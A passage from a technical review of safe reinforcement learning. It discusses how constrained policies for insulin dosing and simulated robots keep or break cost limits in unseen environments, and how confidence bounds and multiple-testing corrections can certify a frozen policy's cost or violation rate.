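| Type 2, pump | 78.8% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Type 2, no pump | 77.3% | 81.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% |

With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 86.8% across the three groups, slightly more than it achieved on its training patients without the shield. But another table in the paper gives smaller gains for the same algorithms, averaging 5.6 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 3.5 for CPO over all types. This is surprising because, for that table, the researchers picked the penalty that gave the best result on the runs they reported. The same test also varied how often patients accept the advice. With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian's time in range was 84.4% when patients accepted every recommendation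 and 80.7% when they accepted half.

A simpler shield, based on fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps, often worsened results. For PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 patients, it cut the hypoglycaemia rate from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised the rate of high glucose from 2.0% to 14.2%. The predictive shield changed PCPO's time in range by only −0.1 to +2.9 points, because it chooses among actions that the policy already favours. It also increased the time needed to evaluate PPO-Lagrangian from 11 seconds to about 434, although this matters less when decisions are five minutes apart.

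Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for the shield. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the network overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL at any point in the next two hours. If the predicted curve stays above 80, the true curve then stays above 70 with the same probability. This follows by subtraction, so the guarantee for new patients depends on whether the assumption holds for them. In a test of how well the network adapts, its average error was about 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults. A margin of 10 is too small for errors of that size. The assumption also has to hold for the actions that pass the check, and the network is more likely to overestimate glucose for those actions than for others.

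### Robots with hidden physics

Physical parameters such as friction raise a similar problem for robots, because the sensors don't measure them. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained two simulated robots on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In each training episode, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction took values between 0.3 and 1.7. The test episodes used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and had more obstacles. The researchers trained each method with three seeds and a cost limit of zero, then tested each policy for 100 episodes.

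Kwon and colleagues' shield infers a short description of the current physics from how the robot responds to its actions. When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It accepts an action only if the predicted position is safe by a margin based on the size of its recent prediction errors. If no action passes, it takes the one with the best safety score. They combined the shield with a change to training that steers the policy away from actions with a high expected cost.

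In the new physics, this combination kept cost low on all four tasks and earned competitive reward. CPO and an algorithm called Saute, which gives the policy a running count of its remaining cost allowance, also kept cost low but earned much less reward. Results for the other constrained algorithms varied widely between tasks and training runs. The shield added much less running time here than in the diabetes experiment. The full method increased an episode's running time by 5% to 45%, and the shield had to check actions on 7% to 29% of steps.

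The test changed the physics and the number of obstacles together, so it can't show which change caused the failures. A policy that works under low friction may fail only because the floor is more crowded. Testing each change separately would have taken little extra work, since the policies were already trained.

Kwon and colleagues also bound the long-run share of unsafe steps by

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1 - \delta),$$

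where $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. In the experiments $\delta$ was 2%. If some action always passes, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. If none passes on 10% of steps, it allows 118. To guarantee a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, $\bar\epsilon$ would have to be at most about 0.5%, and nobody knows $\bar\epsilon$ for a new environment before testing there. The bound could never establish the limit of zero that the policies trained to meet. The shield also spends the first 100 steps of each episode collecting prediction errors, before it has a margin to apply.

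### Moved obstacles and new speed limits

Another approach keeps the agent's network weights fixed but lets it learn about a new environment by giving the network the history of earlier episodes as an input. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called SCARED. Its policy isn't strictly frozen, because the same observation can lead to a different action later on.

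Moeini and colleagues included two kinds of new environment in their experiments. In the milder kind, a simulated animal ran under speed settings left out of training. These settings were between 0.5 and 1.0 times a base speed, in steps of 0.05, so most held-out values lay between values the agent had seen. Moeini and colleagues describe this as a test within the training distribution.

The harder kind of test moved the obstacles. In one task, the agent crosses a 9 by 9 grid with, for example, 25 obstacles, each costing 1 whenever the agent steps on it. The agent knows its own position but can't see the obstacles or the goal. The chance of placing an obstacle in a cell at distance $r$ from the centre was proportional to $e^{-0.5r}$ in training and $e^{0.5r}$ in testing. The goals moved outwards in the same way. Under these formulas, a single obstacle has a 72% chance in training of landing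 among the 37 cells nearest the centre, and a 23% chance in testing. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely as the factor in the exponent grows to infinity, but at 0.5 they still overlap a good deal.

The researchers gave the agent 100 cost limits in each type of task, from 1 to 10 on the grid, 10 to 50 for wheeled and sliding robots, and 0 to 5 for the runners. As SCARED gained experience of a new environment, its episode cost fell and its reward rose, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. An agent trained to imitate the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian did worse. Its cost rose and its reward fell from episode to episode in one of the running tasks, and its cost did not fall in the robot tasks.

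This is the most encouraging of these results for cost limits in new environments, partly because the researchers measured the same cost the agent was trained to limit. But an agent that finds obstacles by stepping on them has to incur some cost to learn where they are. The first episode is the closest to an ordinary test of a frozen policy, because the agent has no earlier episodes to learn from. Reducing the cost over later episodes helps little if the first collision damages the robot.

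### Memorised environments and hidden parameters

These experiments suggest two reasons why cost can rise in new environments. A policy trained on few environments can do well by learning their details, such as a route that happens to avoid the lava on each training grid, because training does not penalise a rule that fails only on other grids. In the extreme case of training on a single patient, the constraint $J_C(\pi, z_0) \le d$ does not limit cost at any other $z$, and the policy has no examples from which to learn how patients differ.

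Hidden parameters cause problems even when training covers many environments. Two patients can have the same glucose reading, insulin on board and meal history but need different doses. A policy that receives only those inputs must give both patients the same dose or distribution of doses. If it was trained on the patient who is less sensitive to insulin, the dose that kept that patient in range could push the other's glucose too low.

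However, giving a policy the environment's parameters doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the cost limit. In the robot experiments, Kwon and colleagues gave the competing algorithms the true values of gravity, friction and other parameters, while their own method had to infer them. Several of the competing algorithms still exceeded the limit of zero during training. A strict limit is hard to meet when the physics changes, even with the true values, and those values help only if the policy learns to use them to act safely.

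### Why a small increase breaks the limit

A rise in cost wouldn't matter if trained policies stayed well below the limit. On tasks where a tempting policy exists, one that earns more reward by exceeding the limit, successful training leaves no such room. Suppose the best policy within the limit, $\pi^*$, had $J_C(\pi^*) < d$, and a tempting policy $\pi'$ earned more. At the start of each episode, the agent could follow $\pi'$ with a small probability $\epsilon$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise. Its expected cost would be

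$$(1-\epsilon)\,J_C(\pi^*) + \epsilon\,J_C(\pi'),$$

which is still within $d$ if $\epsilon$ is small enough, and its expected reward would be higher than that of $\pi^*$. But $\pi^*$ was supposed to be the best policy within the limit, so its cost must be exactly $d$. For example, if a careful robot has a cost of 20 and one that takes shortcuts has a cost of 120, taking the shortcuts in 5% of episodes brings the average to 25. In the language of optimisation, the limit is binding.

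If a policy's expected cost in training equals the limit $d$ and the generalisation gap is $g$, its expected cost in new environments is $d + g$, so any positive gap violates the limit. For example, if the limit is 25, a robot trained to an average cost of 25 exceeds it on floors where it spends 1% more time in hazards.

A binding limit also causes violations when there is no gap between the training and test environments. Suppose training brings the average cost across a family of environments to exactly the limit of 25. Unless the expected cost is the same in every environment, some must be above 25 to balance those below it. A tester should therefore expect the policy to exceed the limit in some new environments, even if they come from the same distribution.

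In practice, training only approximates the best policy, so measured costs can end up above or below the limit. Still, many finish close to it, as in Gronauer's results. Moeini and colleagues found the same tendency in new environments. When they raised SCARED's limit, both its reward and its highest episode cost rose, and the cost followed the limit closely, reaching most of what was allowed at each setting.

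The argument doesn't apply where safety and reward don't conflict. If the quickest route to the goal avoids the hazards, the best policy may have a cost of 5 under a limit of 25, and a gap of 10 would still leave it within the limit. The argument also doesn't explain why the gap should be positive, since a policy with a cost of 25 in training would have a lower cost on floors with fewer hazards.

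### Training to a stricter limit

The obvious reply is to leave a margin by training to a limit $d'$ below the real limit $d$. If the gap after training to $d'$ is $g(d')$, the designer needs

$$d' + g(d') \le d.$$

If new environments add 10 to the cost whatever the training limit $d'$, then $d' = 15$ is enough to meet a limit of 25. If they multiply the cost by 1.4, $d'$ has to be about 17.9, and if they multiply it by 4, $d'$ has to be 6.25. A margin is a reasonable remedy when the shift is mild and predictable, such as when hazards are 10% denser.

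Training with a limit $d'$ below the intended limit $d$ is much less reliable when the policy has memorised its training environments. Some of the agents that Kenton and colleagues tested had no catastrophes in training, so they had already met the strictest possible limit, and it could not be lowered further. A robot that has learned a hazard-free route through one building has a training cost of zero, but it may still incur costs where the hazards are elsewhere. The held-out cost $g(d')$ can then remain above $d$ however small $d'$ is.

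The diabetes results roughly indicate how much safety in training carries over. Among the seven competent algorithms, each extra percentage point of time in range on the training patients was associated with about half a point more on the unseen patients. If that trend continued, a policy would need about 96% time in range on its training patients to reach 80% on new ones. But the trend is based on only seven algorithms, all trained to the same cost limit, so stricter limits might have a different effect.

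Stricter limits also reduce reward, sometimes severely. CPO and Saute lost reward in the robot experiments of Kwon and colleagues, where the limit was zero. The policies that Tetteh and Fleming trained with stricter constraints on a navigation task also lost reward, and the costs of their worst episodes were still far above the limit. Lowering the limit on mean cost may therefore keep the mean within the intended limit in new environments without preventing episodes that far exceed it.

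The designer also has to choose $d'$, and the training environments can't show how large the gap will be. One way is to train policies to limits of 25, 20, 15 and 10, run all four in environments kept out of training, and pick the highest limit whose policy keeps its cost below 25 there. As with choosing a checkpoint, the chosen policy then needs a fresh set of environments for its final test.

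## Confidence bounds on cost and the number of test environments

A policy's average cost in a set of held-out environments is an estimate of its average over all the environments that the tester could have drawn. If the policy averages 20 in 50 new environments and the limit is 25, its overall average may still be above 25. A confidence bound gives a maximum for that overall average, with a stated probability of being right. The tester needs between 59 and hundreds of thousands of environments, depending mainly on which claim the designer wants to support and how high the cost of a rare episode can be.

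### Environments and episodes as the sample

Suppose a tester draws $m$ environments independently and runs a frozen policy for $k$ episodes in each. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the expected cost $J_C(\pi, z)$ between environments, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of episode cost within one environment. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{J}_C) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}.$$

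More episodes in the same environments shrink only the second term. With $\sigma_b = 20$ and $\sigma_w = 15$, the same 1,000 episodes can give very different precision:

| Environments | Episodes in each | Standard error of the average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of environments and repeated answers in place of episodes. Miller recommends adding repeats only until $\sigma_w^2/k$ is small compared with $\sigma_b^2$. In the example, each environment contributes a variance of 625 with one episode and 422.5 with ten, and no number of episodes brings it below 400.

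A common mistake is to treat all the episodes as independent. A tester who runs 1,000 episodes in one environment and sees a standard deviation of 15 would calculate a standard error of $15/\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.47$. This is about 42 times too small as a measure of error for the whole family of environments. With 100 environments and ten episodes in each, the same mistake gives a standard error of about 0.8 instead of 2.1. Miller found an error of similar size in a reading test where many questions share a passage and the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The simplest fix is to average the episodes within each environment, then calculate the standard error from the $m$ averages.

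If a new environment costs no more to run than another episode, as in Safety Gym, one episode per environment gives the most precise average. If an environment costs $c_z$ to obtain and an episode costs $c_e$ to run, the best number of episodes in each is about

$$k = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_z}{c_e}}.$$

If scanning a real building costs 100 times as much as simulating one episode, this comes to seven or eight episodes per building.

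The bounds below all require environments drawn independently at random from some distribution, so they don't apply to layouts a researcher picked by hand. No confidence interval covers environments outside the distribution the tester sampled. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for new tasks from the distribution they sampled and leave deployment under a different distribution to future work. When $m = 1$, the data contain no information about $\sigma_b$.

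### Bounds on the mean cost

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, requires only that the costs are independent and lie in a known range. For $n$ episodes, each in a newly drawn environment and each costing between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the average over the distribution satisfies

$$\bar{J}_C(\pi) \;\le\; \hat{J}_C + c_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each costs at most 1, then $c_{\max} = 1{,}000$, and a margin of 5 requires

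$$n = \frac{1{,}000^2 \times \ln 20}{2 \times 5^2} \approx 60{,}000$$

episodes. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Running several episodes in each environment doesn't reduce the roughly 60,000 environments needed. The independent observations are then the environments' average costs, which also lie between 0 and 1,000, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same number. The bound must hold even in the worst case, where every environment's average cost is either 0 or 1,000, and it doesn't use any evidence that costs vary much less.

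An empirical Bernstein bound does use that evidence. The version that Maurer and Pontil (2009) proved in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* contains the sample variance $V_n$:

$$\bar{J}_C(\pi) \;\le\; \hat{J}_C + \sqrt{\frac{2 V_n \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\, c_{\max} \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

It needs the same assumptions as Hoeffding's. The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. That term allows for rare large costs that didn't turn up in the sample. The table shows the margins at 95% confidence when costs have a standard deviation of 25, the combined spread in the earlier example. The last column shows the normal approximation.

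| Episodes, each in a new environment | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 122 | 94 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 60,000 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For a margin of 5, the empirical Bernstein bound requires about 2,400 episodes, 25 times fewer than Hoeffding's. The reduction is smaller when costs vary more. For a policy with a cost of 0 in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest, the empirical Bernstein bound requires about 8,900 episodes.

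A small test can't show that a policy meets a cost limit of 25 with either bound. Even if every episode had zero cost, the tester would need about 2,400 episodes with Hoeffding's inequality and about 350 with the empirical Bernstein bound, far more than the 10 or 20 test episodes common in safety benchmarks.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) points to newer confidence intervals based on betting. For each candidate value of the mean, the method simulates a gambler who bets that the costs will differ from it, at odds that would be fair if the candidate were right. A gambler facing fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method therefore rejects every candidate for which the gambler reaches that multiple, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. These intervals are often narrower than empirical Bernstein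 ones, but they still require the costs to have a known range.

Bounding the average of the worst tenth of episodes takes far more data. Schnitzer and colleagues describe an inequality that bounds the whole distribution of outcomes at once: with probability $1-\delta$, the measured share of episodes below any given cost is within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true share. With 1,000 episodes, $\epsilon$ is 4.3%, so the tester has to allow for a further 4.3% of episodes costing 1,000. That could add 43 to the overall average and 430 to the average of the worst tenth. A margin of 25 on the worst tenth would take about 295,000 episodes.

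### Bounds on violation rates

If the designer cares only whether an episode exceeds the limit, each episode becomes a yes-or-no outcome, and the tester doesn't need to know the largest possible cost. The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, then requires nothing beyond independent draws. After $K$ violations in $n$ episodes, the upper bound on the violation rate is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

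A policy with this violation rate would do at least as well as the tested policy with probability $\delta$. With no violations, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n = \delta$, so the bound is $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. At 95% confidence, ten episodes without a violation show only that the violation rate is at most 26%. The table gives the number of episodes needed at this confidence level.

| Violations observed | To bound the rate at 5% | To bound the rate at 1% |
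|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 |

The number of test episodes needed grows quickly as a policy's violation rate approaches the tolerated rate. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a tester who observes 100 violations needs 2,275 episodes to bound the rate at 5% with 90% confidence, even though the observed rate is only 4.4%.

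The smallest test, 59 episodes with no violations, is also the hardest for a good policy to pass. A policy that exceeds the limit in 2% of episodes has only a 30% chance of passing. If the tester instead plans 336 episodes and accepts up to ten violations, the same policy passes about 92% of the time, and a policy with a true violation rate of 5% or more still passes at most 5% of the time.

Because a low violation rate doesn't establish a low mean cost, 299 episodes without a violation don't show that the policy keeps expected cost within a limit of 25.

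The 59 episodes must also come from 59 separate environments. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that episodes from one environment are independent only once that environment is fixed, so pooling them gives too much weight to the environments that happened to be sampled. Standard bounds on the share of episodes can therefore use only one episode per environment.

A claim about the share of *environments* whose mean cost exceeds the limit involves two layers of uncertainty, because the tester never observes an environment's mean directly. One approach is to divide the 5% chance of error between them:

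1. Draw 63 environments and run many episodes in each.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the mean cost in each environment, with an error probability of 1% divided by 63. The chance that any of the 63 bounds is wrong is then at most 1%.
3. If all 63 bounds are at or below 25, treat the test as 63 trials without a violation. With the remaining 4% chance of error, this bounds the share of failing environments at 5%.

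The first layer requires only a few more environments than before, but the second requires many episodes. For a policy whose average cost is 15 in every environment, with $\sigma_w = 15$ and a largest possible cost of 1,000, the empirical Bernstein bound requires about 2,500 episodes per environment, or about 160,000 in total, to show that the mean cost is below 25. Schnitzer and colleagues prove a more flexible result that allows some environments to fail the test and some of the individual bounds to be wrong.

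### How normal and bootstrap intervals fail

The normal approximation in the earlier table gives a margin of 4.1 after only 100 episodes. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent costs is approximately normal, but the number of episodes needed depends on how the costs are distributed.

Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 10 on 98% of floors and 900 on the other 2%, where it gets stuck in a hazard. Its true average cost is 27.8, above the limit of 25. A tester who runs it on 50 floors has a 36% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. Every measured cost is then 10, so the standard deviation is zero and the confidence interval for the mean contains only 10. With 200 floors, the tester sees at most one bad floor about 9% of the time, and in those cases the upper end of the normal confidence interval is below 25. The test therefore wrongly passes this policy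 about 9% of the time, though it is meant to do so at most 5% of the time.

A bootstrap interval has the same problem. The program draws thousands of new samples from the measured costs, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If all 50 measured costs are 10, every new sample averages 10 and the interval has zero width. But the two proven bounds both add more than 170 to the measured average after 50 floors, because the tester knows so little about rare costs.

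Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, reviews how large a sample these methods need. The usual rule of thumb is 30, but one published guideline based on simulations is $(5.66\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the costs are. The robot's costs have a skewness of about 6.9, so the guideline gives a sample size of about 1,500 floors. Owen found that with samples of 20 or fewer, a widely used corrected bootstrap in many cases missed the true mean much more often than it should. Another version, the bootstrap *t*, came closer to its stated confidence but produced very wide intervals.

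Owen also cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which implies that no method can give a useful interval for a mean without some restriction on the distribution. A cost that is rare and large enough can change the mean by any amount while almost never appearing in a sample. Knowing the maximum possible cost removes this problem. In a simulator, the episode length and the largest cost per step set this maximum, but some real costs, such as damage measured in money, have no obvious maximum.

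Violation rates have the same problem in a milder form. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 yes-or-no results, and did worse with fewer. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) also found serious faults in the basic bootstrap, and fixed them by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data.

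Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, another formula for yes-or-no results, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is sensible for comparing models, but a certificate's error rate must stay within its stated limit for every possible policy. With the one-sided Wilson formula, 52 episodes without a violation would be enough to bound the violation rate at 5%, seven fewer than with Clopper–Pearson. But a policy with a true violation rate of 5% has a 6.9% chance of producing that result, so the certificate's error rate would exceed 5%.

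### Intervals for a policy and for an algorithm

All the bounds so far apply to one frozen policy. Published intervals in reinforcement learning usually describe an algorithm's average performance over training runs, so the independent observations are the runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) treats each run as one observation when it compares training objectives, however many test examples the run was evaluated on.

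The method that shaped current practice comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Most papers at the time used three to ten training runs per task and reported only an average or median. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that medians from so few runs varied widely. They recommended two tools:

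- The interquartile mean pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest.
- The stratified bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each task, so that every task keeps the same weight, and then recalculates the overall score.

They also found that the bootstrap intervals were too narrow with only three runs.

The interquartile mean is a poor summary of cost because it drops the highest quarter of values, which can contain the unsafe policies. OmniSafe's humanoid results suggested that four training runs had a cost of about 1 and a fifth had a cost of about 294, which would give an interquartile mean of about 1.

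An algorithm's policies can also differ widely even when the confidence interval for its average is narrow. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks and measured the reward. Only about 32% of the resulting reward distributions were consistent with a normal distribution, and some had two peaks. On one pendulum task, around 30% of runs failed, but their rewards fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Confidence intervals hide such failures even more, because they shrink as researchers add runs, even if the runs still vary as much. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs instead.

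In *CRAX*, a careful recent benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) train ten policies for each algorithm and task, measure cost over 128 episodes after training, and plot 95% intervals across the ten training seeds next to a cost limit of 25. They chose ten seeds after finding that the intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. The intervals are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't bound the cost of any one of the ten policies.

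A researcher can estimate how often an algorithm produces a safe policy by treating each training run as a yes-or-no outcome. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this for task success. When all 50 training seeds succeed, its 95% interval for the chance that a new seed will succeed is 92.9% to 100%. If the usual five seeds all produce safe policies, the Clopper–Pearson bound still allows for an algorithm that produces an unsafe policy 45% of the time. For ten out of ten, the figure is 26%. These figures assume that the researcher knows for certain which policies are safe, which requires a separate test of each.

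A company that retrains its policy every month can test each new policy separately and use the interval for the algorithm to estimate how often it will discard one.

### Testing several policies or settings

Testing more unsafe policies makes it more likely that at least one will pass, which is a problem when checkpoints are chosen by their test cost. With 95% confidence bounds, an unsafe policy can still have a 5% chance of passing. If ten such policies are tested independently, at least one will pass about 40% of the time.

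The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. With ten policies, each gets a bound at 99.5% confidence, and the chance that any of the ten bounds is wrong is at most 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, so the tester can run all ten policies in the same environments. The number of environments needed grows slowly with the number of policies because the formulas depend on the logarithm of $\delta$. If no violations occur, bounding the violation rate at 5% takes 59 environments for one policy, 104 for ten and 149 for a hundred. Under Hoeffding's inequality, testing ten policies instead of one raises the number of episodes needed from 60,000 to about 106,000.

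The same correction applies when testing one policy under several conditions. GS and colleagues test each policy at nine combinations of sensor and motor noise and divide the permitted error by nine, so that their conclusion about the whole region of noise levels holds with 90% confidence.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the results that pass, when a study makes many comparisons. This suits a search for promising algorithms but is too weak for a certificate, because it allows some of the policies that pass to be unsafe.

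If the tester can rank the policies in advance, the correction may be unnecessary. Haroon and Fleming use fixed-sequence testing to choose a threshold for selecting training data, and it works equally well for policies. To choose among policies trained to limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25, for example, the tester starts with the strictest and tests each in turn at the full 95% confidence level. The tester stops at the first failure and keeps the last policy that passed. The procedure can certify an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The tester has to fix the order before seeing any results, and if the strictest policy fails, the procedure certifies none of them.

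### Stopping early and reusing a test set

Another way to get too many chances is to check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look good. Suppose a policy has a violation rate of exactly 5%, and a tester plans to stop and pass the policy after 59 episodes with no violations, 93 with one, or 124 with two. Each rule would be a valid test on its own, with an error rate just under 5%, but using all three gives the policy a 9.3% chance of passing.

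To save effort, GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while a certificate still seems achievable. Giving up early on a bad policy can't produce a false certificate, but a tester who also stops at the first favourable result needs a correction. The tester can either plan a fixed number of checks and apply a Bonferroni correction, or use a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously. The betting method provides such a bound, because the gambler's 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money covers all stopping times.

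Reusing a test set after a failure is harder to correct for. If designers look at the floors where a policy got stuck, retrain it and test it again on the same floors, the new policy depends on the test data in ways nobody can count, so there is no fixed number of tests to divide by. If the designers learn only that the policy failed, they can still use Bonferroni. Every attempt before the first pass gives them the same feedback, so the order of policies they try does not depend on the details of the floors. A test set of 104 environments with a rule of no violations could then serve for up to ten attempts.

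Reporting the best of several results can distort a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues found that most of the apparent gains of two Atari methods over an older one came from reporting the newer methods' best scores instead of their final ones.

It is safest to make the final decision using new environments. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) runs its final comparison on new scenarios, with Clopper–Pearson bounds corrected for every policy still under consideration. With a scenario generator, creating new environments takes little more than computing time. A team with recordings of 60 buildings or data from 60 patients can run only one such test at the 5% level, so it has to choose the policy, the number of episodes and the pass rule before it starts.

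## Trained policies tested against a cost limit with confidence bounds

In autumn 2026, two research groups tested trained policies over thousands of episodes each and calculated proven bounds from the results. GS and colleagues bounded the share of episodes in which a policy fails, while Haroon and Fleming bounded a policy's mean cost, which is the quantity that constrained training limits. Both groups used Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and most of their test episodes came from the same generator as the training episodes.

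### An acceptance test for a policy from a vendor

GS and colleagues consider a company that buys a policy, such as software that adjusts mobile-phone antennas, from a vendor who keeps its inner workings secret. The buyer can only send the policy observations and see which actions come back, so GS and colleagues judge the policy on complete episodes. An episode fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or if the episode's cost exceeds a test limit of 100. They count unfinished tasks as failures because a policy can keep its cost low by ending the episode early.

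The experiment covered four algorithms on three tasks, with one training seed each. The algorithms were PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost, and the Lagrangian versions of both, which were trained with a cost limit of 25. Each frozen policy ran for 10,000 episodes in every test setting. It passed if the upper confidence bound on its share of failed episodes was at most 5%. The table shows the results in the unchanged tasks.

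| Task | Policy | Task unfinished | Cost above 100 | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | Fail |
| | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Fail |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| CarGoal1 | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
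| | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | Fail |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Fail |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| PointGoal1 | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Fail |
| | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | Fail |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

PPO-Lagrangian would have passed on both goal tasks if the test had counted only cost. On the ant task, its cost exceeded 100 in four out of five episodes, although it had trained to a limit of 25. With only one training seed per algorithm, these results can't show that TRPO-Lagrangian is generally the better method.

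The TRPO-Lagrangian car policy narrowly failed, with 460 failures when the test allows about 450. Without the Bonferroni correction for nine test settings, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 4.9%, and it would have passed. In two later runs on the unchanged task, the same policy had 459 and 481 failures. With noise added to its actions, it had 435 and passed, but chance could easily explain a difference of 25 failures. Its true failure rate is probably slightly below 5%, too close to the threshold for 10,000 episodes to show reliably that it is below.

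### Policies trained to 25 and judged at 100

The two policies that passed would have failed if tested against the limit used in their training. In the unchanged tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was 29.7 (upper bound 44.7) for the ant, 28.9 (upper bound 43.9) for the car and 29.3 (upper bound 44.3) on PointGoal1.

The bounds are far from the means mainly because of the choice of inequality. GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's, which adds 15 to every mean cost after 10,000 episodes, so the bound would exceed a limit of 25 even for a policy with a measured mean of 11. For reward, they assumed a range of 20,000, which put the lower bound on the PointGoal1 policy's mean reward at −278, compared with a measured mean of 21.7.

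However, the ant policy's mean cost of 29.7 is too far above the limit of 25 to be explained by sampling error. None of its 10,000 episodes had a cost above 100, so the standard deviation is at most 46 and the standard error at most 0.46, which puts the mean at least ten standard errors above the limit. An empirical Bernstein bound would have added at most 2.7 to the mean instead of 15, but the policy would still have failed.

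The result also depends heavily on the cost limit used in the test. GS and colleagues recalculated TRPO-Lagrangian's bounds at other limits. The table gives the bound on the share of failed episodes, averaged over nine settings with small, bounded disturbances to sensors and actions, the mildest kind of noise they tried.

| Task | Limit 25 | Limit 50 | Limit 100 | Limit 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
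| Ant | 80% | 38% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| CarGoal1 | 46% | 22% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| PointGoal1 | 48% | 20% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

The high figures at a cost limit of 25 aren't by themselves evidence that training went wrong, because a policy's mean cost can stay within the limit even when half its episodes exceed it.

Passing the test at a cost limit of 100 is only weak evidence that the mean cost is low. When sensor readings were slightly disturbed, the ant's mean cost rose to 48.8, nearly twice the training limit. It still passed because very few episodes went above 100, and the bound on their share was 3.6%.

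### Changed layouts, noise, delay and physics

GS and colleagues also tested the car policies on layouts that differed from those in training. They describe the changes only as "mild" and "hard". All four policies failed more often on the mild layouts.

| Policy | Unfinished: usual | Mild | Hard | Cost above 100: usual | Mild | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 90.9% | 68.3% |
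| TRPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 94.6% | 67.4% |
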